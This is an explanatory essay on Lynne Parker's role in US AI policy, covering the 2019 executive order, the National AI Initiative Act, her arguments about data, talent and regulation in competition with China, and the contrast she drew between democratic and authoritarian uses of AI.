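# Lynne Parker on American AI leadership and competition with China

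## Who is Lynne Parker, and whose policy was she explaining?

Lynne Parker is an American computer scientist and roboticist who worked on artificial intelligence policy in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research across federal agencies. She served from 2018 to 2022, under Presidents Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and again under Trump for part of 2025. She argued that the United States should keep its lead in AI, partly so that democracies rather than authoritarian governments shape how the world uses the technology. She made much of this case as an official presenting a president's policy, so a reader has to separate her own views from the president's before judging the argument.

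Parker built her technical reputation on research into teams of robots. She wrote her doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how different kinds of robots can cooperate, and worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research center in Tennessee. According to *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*, a profile from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), she joined the University of Tennessee faculty in 2002 and directed the National Science Foundation's division for information and intelligent systems in 2015 and 2016.

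She had her first large part in national AI policy there. With Jason Matheny, who then directed the research agency of the US intelligence community, she co-chaired the task force behind the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan, from the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, set seven strategies for federal research: long-term investment, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. The task force gave particular attention to work that industry was unlikely to pay for. The first strategy called for long-term investment so that the United States would remain a world leader in AI. Trump put that goal in the title of an executive order more than two years later.

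She moved to OSTP in 2018 as assistant director for artificial intelligence. By February 2020 she was deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and in January 2021 she became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office. In 2022 she returned to the University of Tennessee as an associate vice chancellor and led its AI Tennessee Initiative.

### The order and the law

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and cannot appropriate money. This one told research agencies to treat AI as a priority but let each decide how much to budget for it. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a national strategy with six objectives: sustained research investment, wider access to federal data and computing power, fewer barriers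 to the use of AI, technical standards, training, and a plan to protect the American advantage.

Trump gave two main reasons for wanting to stay ahead. One was economic and national security. The other was that continued leadership would let the United States shape "the global evolution of AI" in keeping with its own values and priorities. Parker argues for American leadership on the same two grounds, which appear here as presidential policy signed by Trump.

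Agencies met some of the order's deadlines and missed others, according to dates in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's report on the first year. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending and rules, had 90 days to ask the public which federal data AI researchers needed, but did so in July 2019, about two months late. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards and finished in August, the month the plan was due. A memorandum telling agencies how to approach regulating AI was also due that month, but the White House didn't publish a draft until January 2020.

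Trump assigned the protection plan to his national security adviser, who was to coordinate with the director of OSTP and deliver it within 120 days. He allowed the plan to be classified in full or in part. The part of the strategy most directly concerned with rival countries was therefore led from outside Parker's office and possibly secret, which may explain why she said so little about it in her public talks. The order refers to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" and does not name China.

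Congress then wrote much of the initiative into law through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was enacted on January 1, 2021. *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), in the United States Code, lists four purposes: to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate civilian, military and intelligence research. The act requires a strategic plan, which agencies renew at least every three years. It also provides for an advisory committee and for a task force on a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Parker later co-chaired the task force. The initiative expires after ten years, and its provisions were still in the United States Code (2024).

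The law made parts of the order permanent, but the two differ. A White House statement of January 2021 listed five lines of effort that Congress had carried over: research investment, data and computing, standards, the workforce, and engagement with allies. That list omits the plan to protect the American advantage against competitors. Congress also added provisions that the order lacked, including regular outreach to civil rights and disability rights organizations and a subcommittee to advise the president on AI in law enforcement, including bias and facial recognition.

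OSTP set up the new office on January 12, 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). Trump had eight days left in his term. Under the statute, the director supports the committees, serves as the government's point of contact on AI, talks to outside groups and helps agencies adopt what the research produces. Those duties don't include regulating companies or restricting exports, so Parker's role was to coordinate. For most of her time in the post, she was explaining the same law on behalf of President Biden.

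In 2025 Michael Kratsios, by then Trump's OSTP director, traced that year's AI Action Plan back to the 2019 order in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### The 2019 talk

As assistant director, Parker explained the order to audiences around the government with a standard set of slides. Three versions show how the talk developed over the spring of 2019. The earliest, Parker (2019), in *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, is dated March 27. She used the same title in April, in Parker's *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* for the National Academy of Public Administration, and a new one in June, in Parker's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three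 versions end on the same seven messages:

1. The administration must put AI research funding first, and is doing so.
2. The country must build the infrastructure for complete AI systems faster.
3. Regulation must support innovation and also preserve civil liberties, privacy and American values.
4. Economic competitiveness and national security both depend on solving the problems of the AI workforce.
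5. The armed forces and security agencies must adopt AI faster and use it responsibly.
6. The federal government should use AI to improve its services.
7. The United States must work with like-minded international partners.

The wording hardly changes from one month to the next. Even a numbering mistake recurs, in which the slides on government services and on foreign partners are both labeled seven until the closing summary.

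Most of this is about managing a research and regulatory program. Parker had slides on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a Food and Drug Administration decision to permit an AI-based medical tool, and the $200 million that Trump had directed the Department of Education to put into science and computing education. In March and June she also covered the OECD AI Principles, which are non-binding principles for trustworthy AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They were still a draft in March, but by the June talk the organization's 36 member states and six other countries had approved them. The June slides quote Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, using the phrase "likeminded democracies". In her own seventh message, Parker used the looser term "partners".

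Parker stated the aim of AI that "reflects American values" near the start of her April and June talks and again at the end, but not in the March version. She attributed the aim to "This Administration", and it was already part of government policy. The White House's AI website had a full page on "AI with American Values", which listed freedom, human rights, the rule of law, privacy and respect for intellectual property among those values. In her slides, Parker presented the values mainly as limits on what Americans may do with AI. Regulators are to protect civil liberties while they remove obstacles, and the Pentagon is to adopt principles for ethical use. She did not contrast this in the slides with how any other country uses AI.

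None of the three versions of Parker's slides names China. The March and June versions include one slide about rival countries. It cites a presidential memorandum signed on the same day as the executive order and describes an action plan to protect American security interests against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries", a phrase from the order's sixth objective. Parker left this slide out in April, and the only related text left was a bullet point about protecting the country's "technological advantage".

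In a diagram near the end of the March version, the aim of defense policy is to "ensure continued superiority". Elsewhere in the same slides, and throughout the April and June versions, the aim is "continued national security", and the word "responsible" has been added to the phrase about using AI. Someone softened the wording, but the slides don't show whether it was Parker, a colleague or a reviewer.

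### The letter of February 2020

OSTP published the annual report on the initiative in February 2020, and the White House archive lists it alongside the executive order. The report opens with a letter signed by Kratsios, the chief technology officer, and Parker, his deputy. They wrote that leadership in AI had never been more of an imperative "in a time of global power competition". They said America would keep its position through companies, universities, nonprofits and agencies working together, not through "top-down government policies".

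In 2019, competitors appeared on a single slide late in the talk. Here, competition between powers is part of the case for the whole program. China is again not named in the letter or the chapters that follow it. But the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in those chapters that authoritarian governments were increasingly using AI to infringe on their citizens' rights. It said the best way to counter such uses was for America and its partners to "remain the global hubs of innovation" and so shape how the technology develops.

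That sentence appears in the chapter on regulation, directly after a warning against heavy-handed rules, and it supports that warning. If American leadership holds back authoritarian uses of AI, then a rule that slows American companies does harm abroad as well as at home. The argument also assumes that the country that builds the best systems can influence how other governments use theirs. OSTP asserted this without offering evidence, and a government can buy or copy an American invention while ignoring its makers' values.

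News coverage can easily make such a text look like one person's opinion. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted the opening of the letter as something Kratsios and Parker "said". *Takeaways from new White House annual report on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed a sentence on privacy and dignity to the pair. Both attributions are accurate because Kratsios and Parker signed the letter, but they don't show who drafted it or how strongly either signer felt about any given phrase.

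### Her views and the administration's

A statement is good evidence of a belief when the speaker would probably not have made it without holding the belief. By that standard, official presentations are weak evidence. The March slides are marked "Cleared for Public Use", and their second page, which quotes Trump and Kratsios, is headed "an Administration Perspective". An assistant director would have shown the slide on strategic competitors whether she found the danger pressing, thought it exaggerated or had never given it much thought. Parker's silence about China is equally weak evidence of her views, because the order she was explaining did not name the country and a member of the president's staff had little reason to go further than the president had.

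Some of the administration's language may have been Parker's own, though, since CNAS credits her with leading the development of numerous national AI policies. One way to find her own convictions is to look for ideas she kept when the president changed. The best candidate is the case for public research money. The 2016 task force wanted federal funds to go to research that industry would not fund. OSTP revised the task force's plan under Trump, in the update announced in NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), keeping all seven Obama-era strategies and adding an eighth, on partnerships.

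Parker had made the same case in late 2018, at an event in Washington covered in Biometric Update's *White House task force to update AI plan to maintain industry lead*. She said that because companies were now investing heavily in AI, federal money should go to challenges "that are not going to be solved by the open market". As an example, she said that successful facial recognition needed "millions and millions of examples", and that building AI that could learn in other ways was a cutting-edge research problem. The article's full headline adds "over China", and the reporter wrote about Chinese ambitions to lead the field, but Parker's quoted remarks don't mention the country.

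Unscripted remarks like these are better evidence than slides, because the speaker has to choose the example and supply the reasoning. The same is true of her interviews and her answers on a January 2020 panel, where she discussed China and access to data. But while she was in office, including her months back at OSTP in 2025, she had to defend the president's program. Her statements between 2022 and the end of 2024 carry more weight, since no White House was clearing her text. In those years, though, she was running a university program meant to make Tennessee a leader in AI, which gave her reasons of her own to favor public spending on research and training.

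## What does she say the United States needs to stay ahead of China?

Parker gave her fullest public answer on China on January 10, 2020, as a panelist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The moderator, Martijn Rasser, asked what she saw as America's greatest relative weakness in the global AI competition. She chose access to data, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). She said China was "collecting, buying, stealing data at enormous levels", which gave it an advantage in the kinds of AI then coming into use.

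Most of those systems were deep neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples. They usually become more accurate with more examples, and China could gather more than the United States could. Parker said the United States would "never compete with China on the amount of data" and should be proud of the privacy laws that help explain why. Rather than have the United States try to match China, she wanted researchers to find methods that need less data.

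To show that such methods must be possible, Parker told a story about a small child whose parents read them a picture book with a fish in it more than once. When the parents later take the child to an aquarium, the child looks at a real fish and says "Fish". The child needed only a few drawings to learn this, while Parker had said in 2018 that successful facial recognition needed millions of examples. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, and the National Science Foundation were both paying for work on other kinds of AI. Parker expected breakthroughs, though she would not predict when, and thought China's advantage might then disappear "almost overnight".

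The story leaves out the several years the child spent, before the aquarium trip, looking at moving, three-dimensional things and hearing people name them. A learner with that preparation needs few new examples but has already taken in a great deal of information.

Parker was speaking as an official and used "we" when describing the administration's programs. But she introduced the fish as something "a long-term AI researcher" would notice, and her own field may have shaped her view. In SC19's *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative*, an interview for a 2019 supercomputing conference, she described robots that work with limited bandwidth and noisy communications, and said that more data useful to robots had only recently become available. Having built robots under those conditions, she had good reason to want machines that learn from little data.

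### Learning from data without pooling it

Parker did not expect a breakthrough soon. In the meantime, she said, the government was trying to open more federal data to researchers, perhaps through secure repositories that only people on federally funded projects could use. She also mentioned federated machine learning, which trains one model on data that stays in several places.

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will develop an infection, and none of them may hand over its records. The first has 1,000 patients, the second 3,000 and the third 6,000. A coordinator sends each hospital the same starting model. Each one trains its copy on its own patients and returns only the adjusted values. A real model has a great many of these, but one is enough to show the method. Say the first hospital returns 0.80 for it, the second 0.60 and the third 0.50. The coordinator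 averages them, giving each hospital weight in proportion to its patients:

(1,000 × 0.80 + 3,000 × 0.60 + 6,000 × 0.50) ÷ 10,000 = 0.56

The coordinator sends 0.56 back to all three, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. The finished model has learned from 10,000 patients, while every record has stayed in its own hospital.

Federated learning is one of several privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without seeing the personal information in it. A skilled attacker can still sometimes work out facts about individuals from the values each hospital returns. Engineers often add random noise or encrypt the values to prevent this, with some loss of accuracy or speed.

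In November 2021, by then working for President Biden, Parker extended the idea from hospitals to countries at a Fortune conference (Reilly, 2021, *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation*). She again called China's "massive amounts of data" one of its big advantages. She said like-minded democracies could compete better in fields where their rivals had no guardrails if they used privacy-enhancing technologies together. A cancer registry in one country and a hospital system in another could then improve the same model without either sending patient records abroad.

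She still worried about data after the presidency changed hands, which suggests that the concern was her own as well as the administration's. In 2020 she hoped mainly that new kinds of AI would solve the problem, but in 2021 she gave allies a larger role. The allied plan is limited because China can use the same techniques to draw on records that its own hospitals and companies keep separate. The plan would help democracies most in areas such as medicine, where the useful data is sensitive and they already hold a lot of it.

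### People and computing power

When Parker left the White House in August 2022, she talked more about people and less about data. "The key determinant to global competitiveness comes back to our people," she told Federal News Network. She used this point to argue for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data that her task force was designing. AI research had come to need very large computers and datasets, which usually only big technology companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories had. Talented researchers elsewhere could not run the experiments. Parker said the country could keep its lead only if it let "the full and diverse talent of the nation" take part.

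She had been making a version of this argument for more than three years. In the SC19 interview she said that part of her office's job was to make computing for research more accessible, "beyond just the big companies". The argument also follows from her older view that public money should go to problems the market won't solve. The market is unlikely to solve this one, because a company has little reason to lend its computers to a professor who may publish something useful to its competitors.

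She used "people" to mean more than scientists. In 2021 she told the Associated Press that more Americans needed training in what AI tools can do, "so that they don't treat it as magic". On the 2020 panel she had promoted retraining and said that more than 350 companies had pledged over 14 million training opportunities.

Parker did not mention immigration in her answers on that panel. Earlier that morning Megan Lamberth, one of the think tank's researchers, had called skilled immigrants indispensable to American AI. She proposed raising the cap on H-1B work visas, removing it for applicants with advanced degrees, and creating a new route to residency for foreign graduate students. Parker praised the report that contained these proposals but spoke only about training Americans. She was serving a president who wanted to restrict immigration, which may explain why she left it out.

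The think tank wanted the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research. Parker replied that until a few months earlier nobody had added up what the civilian agencies were spending, so there had been no baseline for an increase. She agreed that more spending would help, but said only that the right amount was between $2 billion and $200 billion.

### Did the data matter?

Many people in Washington shared Parker's concern. At a U.S. House hearing in 2017 or 2018, a speaker warned that China was on course to hold about 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. But Congress had also received a more skeptical account seven months before Parker's panel.

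The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019), which advises Congress, heard testimony on June 7 of that year from Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Ding said that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He complained that people used "AI" for everything from abstract mathematics to drone swarms, and he compared the countries on separate measures. China produced more AI papers, but in 2016 other researchers cited them 15 percent less than the world average and cited American papers 83 percent more. Inventors sought protection abroad for only 4 percent of AI patents first filed in China, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. China ranked second to the United States in people who could apply existing AI tools, but was far behind in experts who could lead original research.

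Ding granted that China had a data advantage in facial recognition, because the police shared data with companies and the state was willing to conduct widespread surveillance of its citizens. He saw only a potential advantage in software for reading Chinese, and stressed that processing Chinese and processing English are separate problems. A country can therefore have a lot of one kind of data without gaining much in other areas, a distinction Parker does not make when she refers to "the amount of data."

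Toner identified government support for basic research as a Chinese strength. She told the commission that the US government had made no major effort to strengthen its own support during the deep learning boom, unlike many other countries, especially China. She recommended more money for the National Science Foundation, as Parker's allies in the research agencies would have, and easier immigration for AI researchers. She also noted that most developers, even in China, built their systems with free software from Google and Facebook.

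The commission's own report that November, as summarized by TechNode (2019), credited China with enormous amounts of data but described its chipmaking as largely inferior and its supply of talent as smaller than America's. Both weaknesses turned out to matter more than China's strength in data.

Four months after Parker's panel, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words, most of them from public web pages. It could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the user's request. This resembles what the child does with the fish, but OpenAI achieved it by using far more data. Parker was right that machines would learn to generalize from a few examples, but the ability came from larger neural networks rather than the different kind of AI she expected. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks that learn from huge datasets.

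The kind of data that mattered also changed. Parker was talking about governments that collect "all of the data on all of our citizens", but language models learned mainly from text on the open internet, which American companies could copy as easily as Chinese ones. Records of faces, movements and purchases contributed little. The privacy laws that Parker refused to apologize for therefore put the United States at less of a disadvantage than she seems to have assumed, at least in this branch of AI. Her argument is stronger for facial recognition, where Ding also saw a Chinese advantage.

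### Chips and distillation

Training a model on that much text takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who was also on the 2020 panel, had said that the computing power behind leading AI results had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Before then it had doubled about every two years. Parker didn't mention chips in her answer, but Rasser had asked her for a weakness, and chips were an American strength.

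Volz and Metz (2026), in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, called chips the "one undeniable advantage" that the United States has over China. The writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued before a Senate committee in June 2026 that those controls are important. His written testimony is Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*.

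In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do under those restrictions when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek improved R1 largely by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct ones. A large store of information about Chinese citizens doesn't help with this method. Later that year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones in an evaluation by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing group.

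American developers and officials objected to another source of data, the answers of American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, perhaps to millions of questions. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models, and in 2026 the US government also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.

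Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because developers rarely publish a full account of their training data.

Parker had accused China of "stealing data" in 2020, so the distillation charge would not have surprised her. But if distillation helped Chinese companies much, some of their most useful data came from American models, and neither privacy law nor federated learning addresses that. Limiting who can query a model, and how often, would do more.

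### How far ahead is the United States?

People measure the lead in either percentages or months, and the two give very different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record. The Chinese state owns China Daily, which has a reason to prefer a measure that makes the two countries look nearly equal.

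A percentage compares scores on the same day, so it depends heavily on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes this easy to see. CAISI ran a leading Chinese model and several American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through the same set of tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
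| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Attacking known flaws in a web browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |

People can cite a large or small gap between the two models, depending on the benchmark they choose. The gap is large on PortBench and small in mathematics, where both models score close to full marks and there is hardly any room for a difference. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking the result.

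CAISI estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking ability, it was only four months behind. That spring, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The research organization Epoch AI compared models released since 2023 and found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Throughout that period, the most capable model by Epoch AI's index has been American.

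Chinese models' lag behind American ones changes with each major release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came third, behind two American models, on an index compiled by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. Chow (2026) described American policy as at a crossroads in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. By late November the concern had reversed. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

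Many of the people who estimate the American lead have a stake in the answer. CAISI is officially tasked with helping to advance American leadership, and it tests Chinese models because the president's AI Action Plan requires it to. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months while arguing that too much regulation could lose it. His argument depends on the lead being real but fragile, and Feith's argument for export controls depends on it being worth protecting. Still, Epoch AI's average falls inside Sacks's range, and Volz and Metz wrote that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Six to nine months is probably about right for publicly released models, though some of these people may be repeating one another.

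Wang gives the same range in Freedom Frequency, and his explanation links talent and computing power, which Parker treated as one problem in 2022. He argues that American laboratories attract talented engineers because they earn more and own more chips, and that many researchers from China come for the computing power as well as the salaries. Parker wanted to provide access to computing power for people in American universities who had none. If Wang is right, computing power helps a country attract talent from abroad as well as use the talent it has, but only if the country lets those people in.

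## How does she contrast democratic values with surveillance, and what follows for regulation?

Parker bases her case for American leadership on a difference in how governments use AI. She described it most directly at the Fortune conference in November 2021, when asked to compare the American approach with China's. Reilly quotes her as saying that democracies did not want to use technology "to repress people or to suppress opinions". She wanted technologies that "affirm democracies", an idea she credited to the Biden administration.

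Parker gave privacy-enhancing technologies as an example of technology that affirms democracy, but few technologies do so by design. A network of cameras that recognizes faces can help police find a lost child or identify everyone at a protest, depending on who controls it and what the law allows. Parker said that AI tools in cybersecurity also have both good and bad uses and need "the right rules". Her contrast between democratic values and surveillance is therefore mostly about differences in laws and institutions, and it doesn't settle how strictly a democracy should regulate AI. She used it to argue against strict rules in early 2020 and for common rules in 2021.

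### Early 2020: a reason for restraint

On January 7, 2020, the White House proposed principles for agencies that regulate how private companies use AI. Regulators were to consider fairness, transparency and safety, but avoid rules that would "needlessly hamper" innovation. Parker said the administration "purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations" (O'Brien, 2020, *WH proposes guidelines for regulating use of AI*).

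Three days later, on the CNAS panel, she said the proposal was the first of its kind in the world that "actually has teeth". An agency that wanted to regulate AI had to send its draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that reviews regulations, which would now check it against the principles. Once the principles were final, agencies would have 180 days to plan how to apply them in their own fields. These requirements applied only to agencies, and the principles did not oblige any company to change a product. Terah Lyons, who ran the industry-backed nonprofit Partnership on AI and had worked in the White House science office under Obama, told O'Brien that clear ways of holding AI systems accountable were missing.

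Parker argued for this light-touch approach at an event in Washington early that year. According to the Security Industry Association's *Development of Artificial Intelligence, Facial Recognition Should Not Be Impeded*, she firmly believed it is "unethical to not use AI" where the benefits could be important. She thought some countries' use of AI to oppress their citizens was all the more reason for the United States to keep innovating. If regulation held American developers back, she argued, unfriendly governments would lead the technology and the United States would "no longer have trusted sources" of it. She warned that a ban on facial recognition would "help our adversaries move ahead of us technologically".

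Her point about trusted sources is reasonable. A government that buys cameras from a rival's companies may not know where the images go. But a country that bans facial recognition doesn't need a trusted supplier for its own police, although its allies might need one. She also didn't separate developing the technology from using it. Biometric Update's *AI policy advisor says facial recognition bans could spread to states* described the bans that San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already adopted, which covered police and other government agencies. Companies could still develop facial recognition and sell it elsewhere. They lost some customers, but that is a much smaller loss than the one Parker described.

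Parker objected to surveillance by authoritarian governments, but the White House principles she was defending covered rules for the private sector and did not address the American government's own surveillance. As O'Brien noted, they did not affect how law enforcement agencies used facial recognition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) pointed out that they took no position on regulating facial recognition at all.

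The Security Industry Association had a reason to publicize her remarks. Its members include manufacturers of facial recognition tools, according to Roll Call's *Advocates to press Biden, Congress on facial recognition curbs* (2020). In the same article Evan Greer, who campaigns against the technology, complained that companies and intelligence agencies gain power in Washington by raising "the specter of national security concerns". The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued more broadly that industry and security figures were using competition with China to resist rules on antitrust and data privacy. Parker was not speaking for a company, and an argument can be sound even when it suits an industry. But anyone can use her argument against almost any rule, because almost any rule burdens someone. To justify dropping a particular rule, she would have had to show that it slowed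 American developers enough to matter.

Parker made the argument in writing in June 2020, in *The American AI Initiative*, an article for the OECD's AI policy website. It repeats, almost word for word, the claim about hubs of innovation from the White House's February report. Kratsios had used part of the same sentence with reporters in January, so the wording was the administration's, and Parker's remarks on facial recognition are better evidence of what she believed.

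### 2021: a reason for common rules

By June 2021 Parker was working for Biden, and she told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Republic, that she was looking closely at Europe's efforts to limit risky uses of AI. She now treated the comparison with China as a reason for limits, saying Europe's efforts were about like-minded countries showing how to use AI without the human rights violations seen in China.

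She went further at the Fortune conference that November, calling the European Commission's proposed AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". Fortune strengthened this in its headline, writing that the United States "should model" Europe's approach. The act, proposed in April, sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, put strict duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. It would also have stopped police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Parker did not discuss individual provisions, so it is unclear whether she had changed her mind about facial recognition.

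Parker argued that people won't use a system they don't trust, and that because good rules can create trust, "the right regulation can actually spur innovation". She wanted the demands on a system to depend on its risks. If no one's life or civil rights were at risk, she thought people could accept an AI system they didn't fully understand, just as doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. In riskier cases, she wanted the system to be able to explain its decisions, though she admitted that the most accurate systems were often the hardest to understand.

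This was only a partial reversal, because she objected to a patchwork of state and local rules in both years. On the 2020 panel she said that some federal principles would be "pro-innovation", because without them states and cities would write their own rules and companies would have to do something different in each place. That objection is compatible with either policy, since a single national rule can be strict or loose. Her position changed more in how much federal regulation she was willing to praise, moving from guidance that restrained regulators in 2020 to a comprehensive law in 2021.

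In October 2022, two months after leaving the White House, Parker asked agencies to consider what regulation was needed in the fields they already oversaw, MeriTalk reported. She said an overarching approach that treated all AI the same "won't work". She had taken a similar position in January 2020, when she said that driverless cars and medical devices raised very different regulatory problems. This doesn't quite contradict her praise for the European act, which also varies its requirements by use. But the act puts those requirements into one law, and Parker preferred to start from existing agencies.

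At the same event she spoke well of the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It had no legal force, but she expected it to influence companies through what she called the "bully pulpit". Two years earlier she had been proud of a policy because it was enforceable. She also said in 2022 that the Trump and Biden administrations had more in common on AI than not. Her record supports this on agency-led regulation and China, but less so on Europe, where her tone changed with the president. She had left office by October 2022, so regulation by sector is probably what she favored herself.

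### Which allies, and how much agreement?

Parker's view of alliances changed in a similar way. At the January 2020 event, Rasser asked whether disagreement among allies over regulation would make it harder to counter authoritarian uses of AI. He mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, a body proposed by Canada and France that the United States had declined to join. Parker replied that a single shared approach was a "great ideal" but not realistic, because countries differ on questions such as how much privacy is enough. She said each nation had to define rules that made sense for itself.

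She preferred to work through the OECD. It had already produced the OECD AI Principles, and it was setting up an observatory to collect national policies and a network of experts to compare them. She said the OECD's work was "already ahead" of what the Partnership wanted to do, and presented this as the administration's view.

The administration changed its mind within five months, and the United States joined the Partnership at its launch on May 28, 2020. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported Kratsios's assurance that, at American insistence, the Partnership would not be "a standard-setting or policymaking body". He also said that Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), published the day before the launch, argued for joining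 by describing how the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to punish critics of its pandemic response. A partnership that could not make policy was easier to reconcile with Parker's doubts about shared regulation. Her OECD article, published two weeks after the launch, praised the OECD's work but did not mention the Partnership.

By November 2021, Parker wanted like-minded democracies to look "consistently" at how to regulate. That is still weaker than a single set of rules but much stronger than leaving each country to decide alone.

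In July 2024 the Partnership and the OECD formed a combined body of 44 members (OECD 2024). This brought the Partnership into the organization that Parker had thought better equipped to do the work.

Limiting membership to like-minded democracies has been harder. In February 2026 the Partnership welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, and the same paragraph of GPAI (2026) refers to expanding "on the basis of shared values". The OECD principles ran into this problem much earlier. The OECD notes that they were the basis for AI principles endorsed in June 2019 by the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. Those principles call for respect for human rights and democratic values. On the 2020 panel, Parker mentioned the G20 agreement with a "caveat that I won't get into". If China can endorse the text and keep its surveillance system, then separating the two camps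 would take enforced rules, not just agreement on principles.

### Surveillance in China

Strong evidence supports Parker's account of surveillance in China. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy*, described authorities in regions such as Xinjiang combining facial recognition cameras with compulsory DNA samples and monitoring of Wi-Fi networks. He cited a State Department estimate that they had arbitrarily detained between one and two million people. The system has since grown, and Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. He writes that new language models, including DeepSeek's, can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras at once for, say, someone in a green hoodie.

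Even so, the system has limits. In November 2022 thousands of people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. In 2024 tens of thousands of students cycled overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, catching officials off guard even though they had watched the rides for weeks. Weber also cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the party's millions of informers have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Without AI, China would still be a repressive state, but it would be less efficient at repression.

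China built its surveillance system while the United States led in AI, which weakens the claim that American leadership is the best way to counter authoritarian uses. The lead seems to have made little difference inside China, and American companies supplied some of the tools. Feldstein listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Thermo Fisher among firms that had provided advanced technology to repressive governments. In 2025 an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had done much to design and build China's system. The investment arm of the American chipmaker Qualcomm also backed SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company that the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang. Limits on exports and investment deal with this involvement directly, which a bigger research lead does not. Without such limits, a bigger lead may give American companies more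 to sell.

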